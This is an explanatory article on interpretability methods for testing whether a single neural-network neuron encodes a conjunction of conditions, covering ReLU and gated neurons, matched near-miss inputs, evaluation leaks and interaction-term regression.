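# Testing whether a single neuron in a neural network encodes a conjunction of conditions

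## What it means for one neuron to encode a conjunction

A neuron in an artificial neural network encodes a conjunction when it responds if several conditions hold together and does not respond if only some of them hold. Conjunctions matter to interpretability researchers, who try to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal parts, because much of what a language model has to store takes this form. For example, the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball depends on both names, and a model that treated either one alone as partial evidence would be wrong about many other people. In a December 2023 study of how a language model recalls athletes' sports, a Google DeepMind team describes the task as a lookup table in which every entry is an AND over the words of a name. The network has to combine the two conditions somewhere between the name and the answer, and a single neuron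 is the simplest place where that could happen.

### The neuron and its place in a transformer

A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the bias. The total is the neuron's pre-activation. A fixed nonlinear function turns the pre-activation into the activation, which is the neuron's output. The easiest such function to reason about is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone:

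activation = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + bias)

Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a small example without a bias. With inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, the weighted sum is 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Another neuron in the same layer has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum on the same inputs is about −3.02, so ReLU sets its activation to zero.

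A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a long vector of numbers for each position in the text (a position is roughly a word or a piece of a word). Attention layers move information between positions. MLP layers, also called feed-forward layers, contain the neurons and process each position separately. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 MLP layers with just under 50,000 neurons each (Sanderson, 2024, *How might LLMs store facts*). Every neuron has a separate activation at every position.

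MLP layers process each position separately, so a neuron can respond at the word "Jordan" to the preceding "Michael" only if an earlier attention layer has carried that information across. Suppose it has. In Sanderson's simplified picture, one direction in the vector space represents the first name Michael and another, nearly perpendicular, represents the surname Jordan. A vector that encodes either name has a dot product of 1 with that name's direction. If a neuron's weights are the sum of the two directions, its weighted sum is 2 for Michael Jordan and at most 1 for Michael Phelps or Alexis Jordan. After a bias of −1 and a ReLU, which sets negative values to 0, the neuron outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for the other two.

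### How the bias makes an AND gate

Write A and B for two conditions, each equal to 1 when true and 0 when false. For such inputs ReLU(A + B − 1) is exactly A AND B, an identity on which Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, build their theory. The weights alone do not make the gate. With both weights fixed at 1, the bias decides what the neuron computes:

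| Input | Bias 0 | Bias −0.5 | Bias −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron adds its inputs when its bias is 0 and acts as an AND gate when its bias is −1. Between those values it is partly conjunctive. At −0.5, for example, one condition alone still produces a third of the response that both produce together. Below −1 the neuron is still an AND gate, but its response gets weaker as the bias falls, and at −2 it never activates.

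The neuron with bias 0 acts as an OR gate if all that matters is whether its activation is above zero, since either condition is enough to switch it on. But its value is 2 when both conditions hold, where a true OR would give 1, and later layers receive that value. No single ReLU neuron with positive weights on A and B can output 1 when either or both conditions hold and 0 when neither does, because the slope of ReLU never decreases as the sum grows, but two neurons together can. Kang's *Deep feedforward networks* presents a standard network for exclusive or ("one or the other, not both") whose two hidden neurons have identical weights and biases of 0 and −1. Subtracting twice the second neuron's output from the first's gives exclusive or, and subtracting it once gives OR. If the activation function instead jumped from 0 to 1 and then stayed flat, a single neuron could compute OR with a bias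 of −0.5 or AND with a bias of −1.5.

Many transformers replace ReLU with a smoothed version called GELU, which dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. The Google DeepMind team treats GELU as a soft ReLU that can still serve as a reasonable AND gate.

### Gated neurons

Recent models mostly use a different unit. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the language models built with SwiGLU, a gated design that dates from 2020, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) still describes it as a common choice. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights and so takes two readings of the same vector, a gate reading g and a linear reading u. Its activation is their product, after a nonlinear function called Swish has acted on the gate:

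activation = Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g × sigmoid(g)

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, so Swish(g) is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is strongly negative. Multiplication is a second way to compute a conjunction. If the gate reading equals A and the linear reading equals B, then without any bias the activation is about 0.73 when both conditions hold and zero otherwise.

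The angle between a gated neuron's two sets of reading weights does not show whether the neuron combines two different conditions or checks for one concept twice. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) found that the two sets are mostly close to perpendicular across 12 models, which would suggest two separate conditions. Yet in several neurons that they examined closely, both readings responded to a single concept. One neuron in the model OLMo-7B, for instance, promotes the word "well" when both of its readings indicate that "well" is a likely next word, and its highest activation in their sample was on "Oh,". This is possible because one direction can lie fairly close to two perpendicular ones, as (1, 1) does to (1, 0) and (0, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and argue that it makes detection more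 precise, because the neuron activates positively in a smaller region of the space. As an illustration, they also describe a neuron that would combine two distinct conditions, with a gate that responds to "a verb comes next" and a linear reading that responds to the word "review".

Gating also makes the sign of the activation meaningful. When the gate is open and the linear reading is negative, the activation is strongly negative, and the neuron subtracts from the vector what it would add if the reading were positive. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a neuron whose strongest positive activations fall on the English pronoun "it" and whose strongest negative ones fall on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A gated neuron is therefore "quiet" only when its activation is close to zero, because a large negative value is also a response.

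### Two neurons that peak on the same inputs

An invented example will serve from here on. Condition A is "the word is 'cell'", and condition B is "the passage is about prisons". Someone measures two neurons on inputs of all four kinds and averages the activations:

| Input | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| "cell" in a prison passage (A and B) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| "cell" in another passage (A only) | 0.3 | 1.3 |
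| Another word in a prison passage (B only) | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Another word in another passage (neither) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Both neurons reach their highest activation, 2.4, on "cell" in prison passages, but only the first is conjunctive. In the second, the word adds 1.3 and the topic adds 1.1, each whether or not the other is present, and 2.4 is their sum. A researcher who collected only the inputs with the highest activations, a usual first step, could easily give both neurons the same description.

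The Google DeepMind team calculates what it calls the non-linear excess by taking the mean for both conditions, subtracting the means for A only and B only, and adding back the mean for neither. The result is zero for a sum, positive for an AND and negative for an OR. Here it is 2.4 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.0 = 1.9 for the first neuron and 2.4 − 1.3 − 1.1 + 0.0 = 0 for the second. Two simple formulas reproduce the means exactly, ReLU(2.2A + 2.1B − 1.9) for the first neuron and ReLU(1.3A + 1.1B) for the second. On this account, both conditions have positive weights in both neurons, and the first neuron is conjunctive mostly because of its bias.

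### Responding, computing and being used

"This neuron encodes A AND B" can mean three things, which people often confuse. The first is that the neuron responds to the conjunction, which is a claim about its pattern of activations. The second is that the neuron computes the conjunction by taking in A and B separately and combining them with its own nonlinear function. The third is that the network uses the neuron to represent the conjunction, so changing its activation in the relevant cases would change how later layers behave.

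The first neuron's mean responses in the example don't determine what it computes. Suppose an earlier layer has already detected whether "cell" occurs in a prison passage and outputs a signal C, equal to 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes ReLU(0.3A + 0.2B + 1.9C) then has means of 2.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.0, identical to those in the table. Averaging over the four kinds of input can't reveal that this neuron only adds its weighted inputs.

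Something similar happens in real models. The DeepMind team measured how much of the excess in neurons that directly affected the model's answer about an athlete's sport arose at each neuron's own GELU. The median share was about 23%. The rest was already present in the pre-activation, so earlier MLP layers had combined the names before these neurons received them. The team warns that the experiment involved many subjective choices, but the result held up when they varied them, and the conclusion would stand even if the true share were well above 23%.

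A neuron could compute a perfect AND that later weights ignore or cancel, so showing that the network uses the conjunction requires separate evidence. In *Use and usability*, a review spanning philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish between internal states that carry information, those that carry it in a usable format, and those that the system actually uses. They point out that training a decoder to extract the information shows at most that the system could use it. Harding's 2023 criteria for representation in language models, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, similarly separate bearing information about a property from using that information to perform a task.

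The reverse also occurs. The DeepMind team found a neuron that was more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Replacing its activation with an average raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and replacing it with zero raised the error to 0.559. The model plainly used the neuron, but the neuron's input weights partly matched the direction it wrote to, which suggests that it was partly amplifying a baseball signal that earlier layers had already computed.

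*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of image networks, argues that certain neurons detect curves, and it uses separate evidence for each of the three matters. Photographs and synthetic drawings show what the neurons respond to, the incoming weights show how the network builds the detectors, and the neurons of later layers show how the network uses them.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

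A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The standard example, which Olah and colleagues discuss, is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Superposition is one hypothesis about why such neurons occur: a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons, and spreads each feature over many of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows in small networks how this can work. The features lie along nearly perpendicular directions, and a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of these. The interference between features stays tolerable as long as few are active at once.

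A network with a separate neuron for every pair of 1,000 conditions would need 499,500 neurons, but one in which pairs share neurons can use far fewer. Researchers still dispute how many neurons in language models are polysemantic. It still makes sense to study single neurons because, as Elhage and colleagues explain, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons special directions in their layer. Rotating the vectors that pass between layers and adjusting the surrounding weights gives an equivalent model, but this is not generally true of an MLP layer's activations.

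### What else could produce the same activations

Suppose a neuron's highest activations all fall on "cell" in prison passages. The neuron may be responding to just one of the conditions. If "cell" appears mostly in prison stories in the sampled text, a neuron that responds to the word alone will seem to respond to the topic too. The neuron may also be adding two separate responses, as the second neuron in the example does. Neuroscientists call a response to one variable pure selectivity, a sum of separate responses linear mixed selectivity, and any response to a combination that differs from that sum nonlinear mixed selectivity (Taylor and Xu, 2024, *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*). A cell that responds only to one particular conjunction is a special case of nonlinear mixed selectivity. Cells in the prefrontal cortex of macaques show many other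 interactions, some seemingly random, so a nonzero excess over the sum is not enough to establish an AND.

A neuron that counts conditions is harder to spot. Suppose a third condition, D, is "the passage mentions a guard", and a neuron computes ReLU(A + B + D − 1). When D is false, this is exactly the AND gate for A and B. But the neuron responds whenever at least two of the three conditions are true, so it also responds to "cell" in a story about a bank that mentions a guard but no prison. The efficient construction of Hänni and colleagues is built from neurons of this kind. Each one responds when at least two conditions from a small random set are true, and the network recovers any particular AND by averaging over the neurons whose sets contain both of its conditions.

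A neuron may also respond to a property that accompanies A and B rather than to their conjunction. In a prison passage, "cell" nearly always means a locked room. A neuron that responds to any word for a locked room could have much the same four means as the first neuron in the example, but it would respond just as well to "dungeon" in a fairy tale, where neither A nor B is true. The four means would not show this difference unless the test inputs included such words.

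Finally, a neuron may encode more than one conjunction. It might respond to "cell" in prison passages and also to "pitch" in reports on baseball, which makes its rule an OR of ANDs. A description that covers only one of these conjunctions is true but incomplete. The conjunctions can also be related. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit that detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately, then combines them in neurons that respond to either.

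An OR of ANDs can also require more than one layer, as the Google DeepMind team shows with athletes' names. Suppose a ReLU neuron reads first names and surnames directly and responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. The weighted sum for each name exceeds the neuron's threshold, so the two sums together exceed twice the threshold. The sums for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan contain the same four terms and have the same total, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold. If a ReLU neuron responds to the two real players and to neither of the mixed names, an earlier layer must have combined the first names with the surnames.

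## Building test inputs in which only one condition holds

Most claims that a neuron encodes a conjunction start from its strongest activations. A researcher runs a large body of text through the model, sorts the inputs by the neuron's activation and reads the top ten or twenty. If they all contain "cell" in a passage about prisons, "'cell' AND prisons" is a reasonable guess. This list can't confirm the guess, because both conditions hold in every input. To confirm it, the researcher needs near misses, in which only one condition holds, such as "cell" in a biology textbook or another word in a prison story. In the Google DeepMind study of athletes, "Michael Duncan" is a natural near miss for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan.

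### What a list of top activations leaves out

The list of sentences that most activate a neuron also depends on the text the researcher uses. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a set of neurons in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. (Their neurons are entries of the vector that the last layer outputs for a sentence, not MLP neurons.) For each neuron, they collected the ten sentences that most activated it in each of several datasets. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what particular songs mean. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described dated events, such as an air battle in September 1940, and those from novels described someone taking a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or coat.

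Pairs of annotators read lists of ten sentences without knowing which lists held a neuron's top-activating sentences and which held random ones. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the neurons' lists but in only 14% of the lists of random sentences, so they were not simply seeing patterns in every list. But the average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four datasets, and lists for random directions in the vector space had patterns just as often (82%) as lists for neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of the space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. A shared pattern is therefore weak evidence of what the neuron encodes. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing an interpretation on several datasets.

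Top activations also account for only a small part of a neuron's effect. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how the accuracy and the prediction error changed on each image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% for about 31%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Mid-range activations matter especially when testing for a conjunction. The second neuron of the running example has a mean activation of 1.3 on "cell" outside prison passages, roughly half its mean when both conditions hold. Those inputs would show that the neuron adds the effects of the two conditions, but they would never appear among its top activations.

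### Testing descriptions on new sentences

In 2023 OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. To score each description, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) built two sets of test sentences for each of 300 neurons, chosen from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the description. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and left out the invalid and ambiguous ones.

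On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the examples that fit its description, and the description fit 50% of the examples on which the neuron activated. The mean F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.56, compared with zero for randomly paired neurons and descriptions. A neuron described as responding to days of the week did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence but did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia that named no day. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so some of these errors may be faint responses. OpenAI's score did not predict which descriptions in this group would hold up, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1.

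Huang and colleagues explain the gap with an invented neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". OpenAI computed the score from ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Only an excerpt containing "2001" could expose the mistake. If one excerpt in 10,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 1 in 2,000.

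In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) measured how much the choice of test inputs matters. They took neurons with known or well-fitting labels and made each label too broad by also attaching it to random inputs, until it covered twice as many. A good score should then fall. The correlation fell noticeably for 99.9% of the neurons when they computed it on all inputs, but for only 60% when they used a sample that was half top-activating inputs and half random ones. They count descriptions that leave out a neuron's context as the same kind of error. An example is "bird" for a neuron that responds only to flying birds, which omits one condition of a conjunction.

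### What random negatives miss

The opposite mistake is to call a neuron conjunctive when it also responds to each condition alone. Random negatives are also a poor way to detect this, because few of them meet exactly one condition. In the running example, suppose "cell" is 1 word in 5,000, prison passages make up 1/200 of the text, and a tenth of all occurrences of "cell" are in prison passages. Among 10,000 random inputs in which the conjunction is false, about 2 have "cell" in another passage and about 50 have another word in a prison passage. In the remaining 9,948 or so, neither condition holds.

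Suppose that an activation above 1.0 counts as a response and that every input has the mean activation of its kind. The second neuron's means are 1.3 for A only and 1.1 for B only, so it responds to all 52 near misses and to no other negatives. Its false-alarm rate on these negatives is only 0.5%, but it is 100% on matched negatives, which are as close as possible to the positives but have one condition false. (With real activations, which vary around the mean, the 100% would be somewhat lower.) The first neuron, with means of 0.3 and 0.2, gives no false alarms on either set.

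Precision, the share of the neuron's responses for which both conditions really hold, changes with the choice of negatives even more. For the second neuron:

| Test set | Correct responses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 positives, 100 random negatives | 100 | 0.5 | 99.5% |
| 100 positives, 10,000 random negatives | 100 | 52 | 66% |
| 100 positives, 100 matched negatives | 100 | 100 | 50% |
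| A million words of ordinary text | 20 | 5,160 | 0.4% |

The last row follows from the same frequencies. A million words contain about 20 uses of "cell" in prison passages, 180 uses elsewhere and 4,980 other words in prison passages. Because the conjunction is so rare, a neuron with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% is wrong more than 99% of the times it responds. Precision depends on the mixture of inputs, so no single precision figure describes the neuron. A test should instead report its activations separately for each of the four cases.

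The names of these measures are confusing. Huang et al. and Oikarinen et al. treat the description as the predictor, so they call the share in the last column "recall" and use "precision" for the share of positives on which the neuron responds.

With random negatives, some common scores are nearly identical for the two neurons. For example, the mean activation on positives minus the mean on the 10,000 random negatives is 2.399 for the first neuron and 2.394 for the second. With matched negatives, half of each kind, the differences are 2.15 and 1.20. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in real networks. When they removed half of a concept's correct labels, which makes the description too narrow, this score fell noticeably for only about 60% of the neurons. F1 and the ordinary correlation passed both of their checks, while other measures failed mainly because they work poorly for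 rare concepts.

With a threshold of 2.0 instead of 1.0, the second neuron would count as active only when both conditions hold, and even matched negatives would produce no false alarms. A high enough threshold turns any sum of two responses into an AND. A test that records only "active" or "inactive" can therefore fail to distinguish addition from conjunction, so it is better to record the activations themselves.

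### Writing the conditions as labels

A condition must be specific enough that two people who have never seen the neuron's activations would label an input the same way. Many neuron descriptions are too vague for that. Huang and colleagues report that more than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". One of them, "mentions of pizza and related food items", might cover all Italian food or only what goes on a pizza.

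For condition A in the running example, the tester has to decide whether "cells", "Cell" and the "cell" in "cell phone" count. Condition B is harder to define. A rule such as "one of the previous 100 words is 'prison', 'jail' or 'inmate'" is easy to check, but it can't distinguish a neuron that responds to those three words from one that responds to the topic. The prison passages should therefore include some that contain none of the listed words, such as passages about a warden or a man serving a ten-year sentence, and a person should label them.

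In models that read from left to right, such as GPT-style language models, the text must also establish whether condition B holds by the position where the tester reads the activation. The neuron's activation at "cell" cannot depend on later words. In "He went back to his cell. The prison was quiet", the passage is about a prison, but nothing before "cell" establishes that.

### Filling the four cells

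A four-cell design has inputs for all four cases. Two changes of a single word are enough to produce them:

| Case | Text before the measured word | Measured word |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | The prisoner drew a picture of the | cell |
| A only | The biologist drew a picture of the | cell |
| B only | The prisoner drew a picture of the | garden |
| Neither | The biologist drew a picture of the | garden |

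The sentences in the first and last rows each differ from both middle ones by one word, which changes only one condition. If the neuron's activation changes between two such sentences, that condition is probably the cause. The fourth case, where neither condition holds, is easy to neglect because the neuron should not respond to it. But it gives the neuron's baseline on this kind of sentence, which is needed to calculate the interaction term.

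One such set is not enough. "Garden" might activate the neuron for reasons unrelated to the conditions being tested, and "biologist" differs from "prisoner" in more than its connection with prisons. The tester should use several sentence patterns and, for each word, several replacements matched to it approximately in frequency and number of tokens (the pieces the model splits text into). Sentences built from the same pattern tend to share incidental features. A hundred sentences from five patterns can therefore provide little more evidence than five independent observations, so the number of patterns usually matters more than the number of sentences.

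Changing "prisoner" to "biologist" changes both the topic and the meaning of "cell", from a locked room to a part of an organism. To separate the two effects, the tester can add sentences that change only one of them. In "The monk drew a picture of the cell", the cell is still a small room, but the topic is no longer prison. "The prison doctor looked through the microscope at the cell" keeps the prison topic but uses the biological meaning. A neuron that combines the word "cell" with the prison topic should respond to the second sentence and not the first. A neuron that encodes "cell" as a place of confinement should not respond to the second.

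The claim being tested determines what to hold fixed. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, point out that a feature for a grammatical contrast should still respond when the words change, while a feature for a particular word need not. In the example, replacing "prisoner" with "convict" should leave a conjunctive neuron's response roughly unchanged, and replacing "cell" with "room" should remove it. Their scale of evidence for feature descriptions places selected activating examples alone at the bottom, then success on unseen positive and negative examples, and at the top, tests with hard negatives and counterexamples that also distinguish the feature from similar ones.

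### Matching, and leaks

Suppose the measured word comes after the tenth position in 80% of the positives and 30% of the negatives. A neuron that responds only to late positions would be right on 80% of the positives and 70% of the negatives. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, would be 0.75.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the general limit. Let S be any property of how the test inputs were made, such as length, position or punctuation. For every rule that depends on S alone,

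balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference, over all sets of values of S, between the probability that a positive falls in the set and the probability that a negative does. In the example it is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which gives 0.75. If S has the same distribution in both groups, TV is zero and no such rule can beat chance. So the sentences needn't all be the same length, as long as length has the same distribution in all four cases. Matching each property separately can still leave a combination of properties unbalanced. This is one reason to prefer minimal edits, which leave nearly everything in the original sentence unchanged.

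Chen found a severe leak of this kind in test data from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features found inside language models. Most of these features come from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the tests, a language model reads a feature's description and a text with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Across 500 features of GPT-2 small, the strongest activation was on the middle token in 91% of the activating excerpts. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the description, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that used the description.

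Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, and the rule scores 0.880 when the marks on the negatives are placed randomly. The language models seldom followed the cue in the few items that could reveal whether they did, so the leak may not have inflated their scores. But passing a test is poor evidence of ability if a blind rule can pass it too. Chen recommends publishing the best score from such a rule next to the main result. For a neuron, the equivalent is to check how well length, position and word frequency alone predict which case an input belongs to.

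### Finding near misses automatically

Writing matched negatives by hand is slow, and several recent methods look for them by computer. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, do this for image networks. Their example is a neuron that responds to cartons but gets the label "cat", because cats often sit in cartons. For each strongly activating image x⁺ they pick a counterpart x⁻:

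x⁻ = the image most similar to x⁺ among all images whose activation is below the neuron's mean

A separate image model measures the similarity. When given both sets of images, a model that writes labels produced more specific and more faithful ones. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) also uses similarity to find close negative sentences, and reports that these are more effective at refuting descriptions.

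The formula is useful for producing a hypothesis but not for testing one, because it selects only images that barely activate the neuron and so excludes any false alarms. A tester should instead use labels to find the most similar input in which exactly one of A and B is true, regardless of how the neuron responds to it. The same caution applies to the "harder negatives" in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which are inactive examples on which a similar feature fires. They can show that a description is too broad, but showing that it is too narrow requires examples on which the neuron is active. The study draws these from every quartile of the activations as well as from the top.

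Language models can also write inputs in which only one condition holds. In *SAGE* (2025), one model proposes a description of a feature and another writes texts to test it. Other models read the resulting activations and accept, reject or refine the description. This repeats until they accept one.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used such a search to test features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. They inserted a few words strongly associated with each feature into ordinary text, which supplies the words without the reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, counting small effects. For 248 features that had not reacted to the insertions, they had a language model write text without reasoning to try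 to activate each feature, and paraphrases of reasoning to try to deactivate it. None of the 248 met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

That definition is strict. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three exceptions of each kind, so the result shows that exceptions exist for these features, but not how common they are. Such a search could find exceptions even for a neuron that is silent on 95% of ordinary near misses. To test a claim about a conjunction, it is useful to have both a search for the worst exceptions and a four-cell set of inputs, fixed in advance, to measure how often exceptions occur.

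### Natural text and held-out data

A neuron may behave differently on invented sentences than on the text that the model was trained on. Part of every test set should therefore come from natural text, and from more than one source, given what Bolukbasi and colleagues found. At the frequencies above, finding 100 natural examples of "cell" in prison passages takes a search of about 5 million words. Finding 100 uses of "cell" elsewhere takes about 560,000 words, and finding 100 other words in prison passages takes only 20,000. An ordinary text search can find the passages, so the model needs to process only those. But natural examples are harder to match than invented ones. For instance, prison passages with "cell" may come mostly from novels, and those without it from news reports. The tester should then compare within novels and within news.

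The second half of Huang and colleagues' method is a useful addition. It starts from the neuron, collecting natural inputs at all levels of activation and labelling them for A and B. This can reveal responses that nobody thought to test, such as a response to "pitch" in baseball reports, which a four-cell set built to test "cell" and prisons would not contain.

The tester should not test the hypothesis on the inputs that suggested it. Oikarinen and colleagues call for separate datasets for writing a neuron's description and for evaluating it. The test should also exclude inputs used to make any other choice, including the threshold and the exact wording of condition B. For constructed sentences, it is safest to hold out whole sentence patterns, because putting a new noun in a pattern already used hardly makes a new example.

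### Three or more conditions

With k conditions there are 2ᵏ cases, which makes 8 for three conditions and 1,024 for ten. If filling them all is too much work, the minimum is k + 1 kinds of input: one in which every condition holds, and one for each condition in which it alone is missing. Inputs in which only one condition holds are a poor substitute. Suppose the claim is A AND B AND D, where D is again "the passage mentions a guard", and compare a true AND gate with the counting neuron described earlier, which needs only two of the three:

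| Conditions that hold | ReLU(A + B + D − 2) | ReLU(A + B + D − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 2 |
| Any two | 0 | 1 |
| Any one | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Both neurons are silent on every input with a single condition, and they differ only on inputs with exactly one condition missing. If a neuron has positive weights on all the conditions and is silent whenever one is missing, it must also be silent when more are missing, so the short design covers those cases. A real neuron may also have negative weights, or its inputs may be features that earlier layers have already combined, so this may not hold. Testing a few inputs from the remaining cases is a quick way to check.

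### When the inputs themselves mislead

Editing a sentence to remove one condition can leave traces of that condition or produce text that no one would write. "The biologist unlocked the handcuffs and returned to the cell" still vaguely suggests a prison, and "The biologist was sentenced to the cell" barely makes sense. This mainly matters when the neuron doesn't respond. If it responds to "cell" even in a cake recipe, the word alone is evidently enough, at least there. If it doesn't respond, the cause may be the missing topic or the broken text. A control edit that is just as clumsy but leaves both conditions true helps to distinguish these causes. If the activation drops after that edit too, the lack of response is only weak evidence that the neuron needs the topic. The tester can also compare the probabilities that the model gives to the measured word in each case, because a neuron that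 responds to predictable words would respond more strongly to "cell" after "prisoner".

Texts that a language model writes on request have a different labelling problem, because they may contain things the request didn't mention. Someone who asks for 100 sentences about gardens and labels them all "not about prisons" may include a few about prison gardens. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that generated inputs in general have incomplete labels, which bias a test towards descriptions that are too narrow. Labelling every input for every condition after it is written solves this problem.

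Sometimes one condition cannot hold without the other. If A is "the word is 'cell'" and B is "the word has four letters", then A without B is impossible, and "A AND B" is equivalent to A. More often, inputs that separate the conditions exist but are rare. "Kong" usually follows "Hong", so a neuron for "Kong" and a neuron for "Hong" followed by "Kong" behave identically on most natural text, and the tester needs examples such as "King Kong" to distinguish them. If no natural example exists, an invented one shows how the neuron behaves on text unlike anything in training, where the model had no reason to learn one behaviour over the other. The tester can then claim only that the neuron responds to A in text where B holds, and that its dependence on B is untested.

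## Fitting a formula to the neuron's activations

Once a tester has inputs for all four cases, the simplest test for a conjunction is a regression with a term for the two conditions together. A and B are again 1 when true and 0 when false:

activation = b₀ + b₁A + b₂B + b₃AB

The product AB is 1 only when both conditions hold. Its coefficient, b₃, measures the interaction between them. If b₃ is zero, the activation is a baseline plus a separate contribution from each condition that holds.

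### The interaction term

The four coefficients follow directly from the four mean activations. b₀ is the mean when neither condition holds, b₁ is what A adds when B is false, and b₂ is what B adds when A is false. That leaves

b₃ = (both − B only) − (A only − neither)

In the running example, the first bracket is the effect of the word "cell" in prison passages, and the second is its effect in other passages, so b₃ is a difference of differences. The word raises the first neuron's activation by 2.2 in prison passages and 0.3 in others, so b₃ is 1.9. It raises the second neuron's activation by 1.3 in both, so b₃ is 0. These values equal the Google DeepMind team's non-linear excess because b₃ is the same quantity with its terms rearranged.

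The evidence for a conjunction is the size of b₃ and its uncertainty. A perfect fit to the means is not evidence, because four coefficients can reproduce any four means exactly. If each case has n inputs and the activations within it have standard deviation s, the standard error of b₃ is 2s/√n. The standard error of a difference between two cases is about 1.4s/√n, so estimating an interaction with the same precision takes twice as many inputs per case.

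Programs for analysis of variance (ANOVA), the usual factorial test, often code the conditions as −½ and +½ instead of 0 and 1. This leaves b₃ unchanged but makes b₁ and b₂ the average effects of A and B. If a neuron computes a perfect AND, with a mean activation of 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, each condition has an average effect of 0.5. Significant separate effects of A and B are therefore not evidence against an AND.

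### Why a positive interaction is not enough

Suppose the neuron's mean activations are 3 for both conditions, 1 for A only, 1 for B only and 0 for neither. Then b₃ = 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1, yet each condition alone produces a third of the full response. Means of 1, 0, 0 and 1, in the same order, give a larger b₃ of 2, although the neuron responds as strongly when neither condition holds as when both do. A stricter test requires that the response to both conditions exceed the response to either one alone, and that the responses to A only and B only be close to the mean for neither.

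Brain-imaging researchers faced the logical problem behind the first requirement when they looked for areas that respond to both of two tasks. Their standard software took the smallest of the separate test statistics and compared it with the values expected if none of the effects existed. Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic* that a significant result then implies only that at least one effect exists. To establish all of them, every comparison must be significant by itself, so the p-value of the conjunction is the largest of the separate p-values. Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005) replied in *Conjunction revisited* by recasting the question as whether k or more effects are present. The claim "A AND B" requires k = 2.

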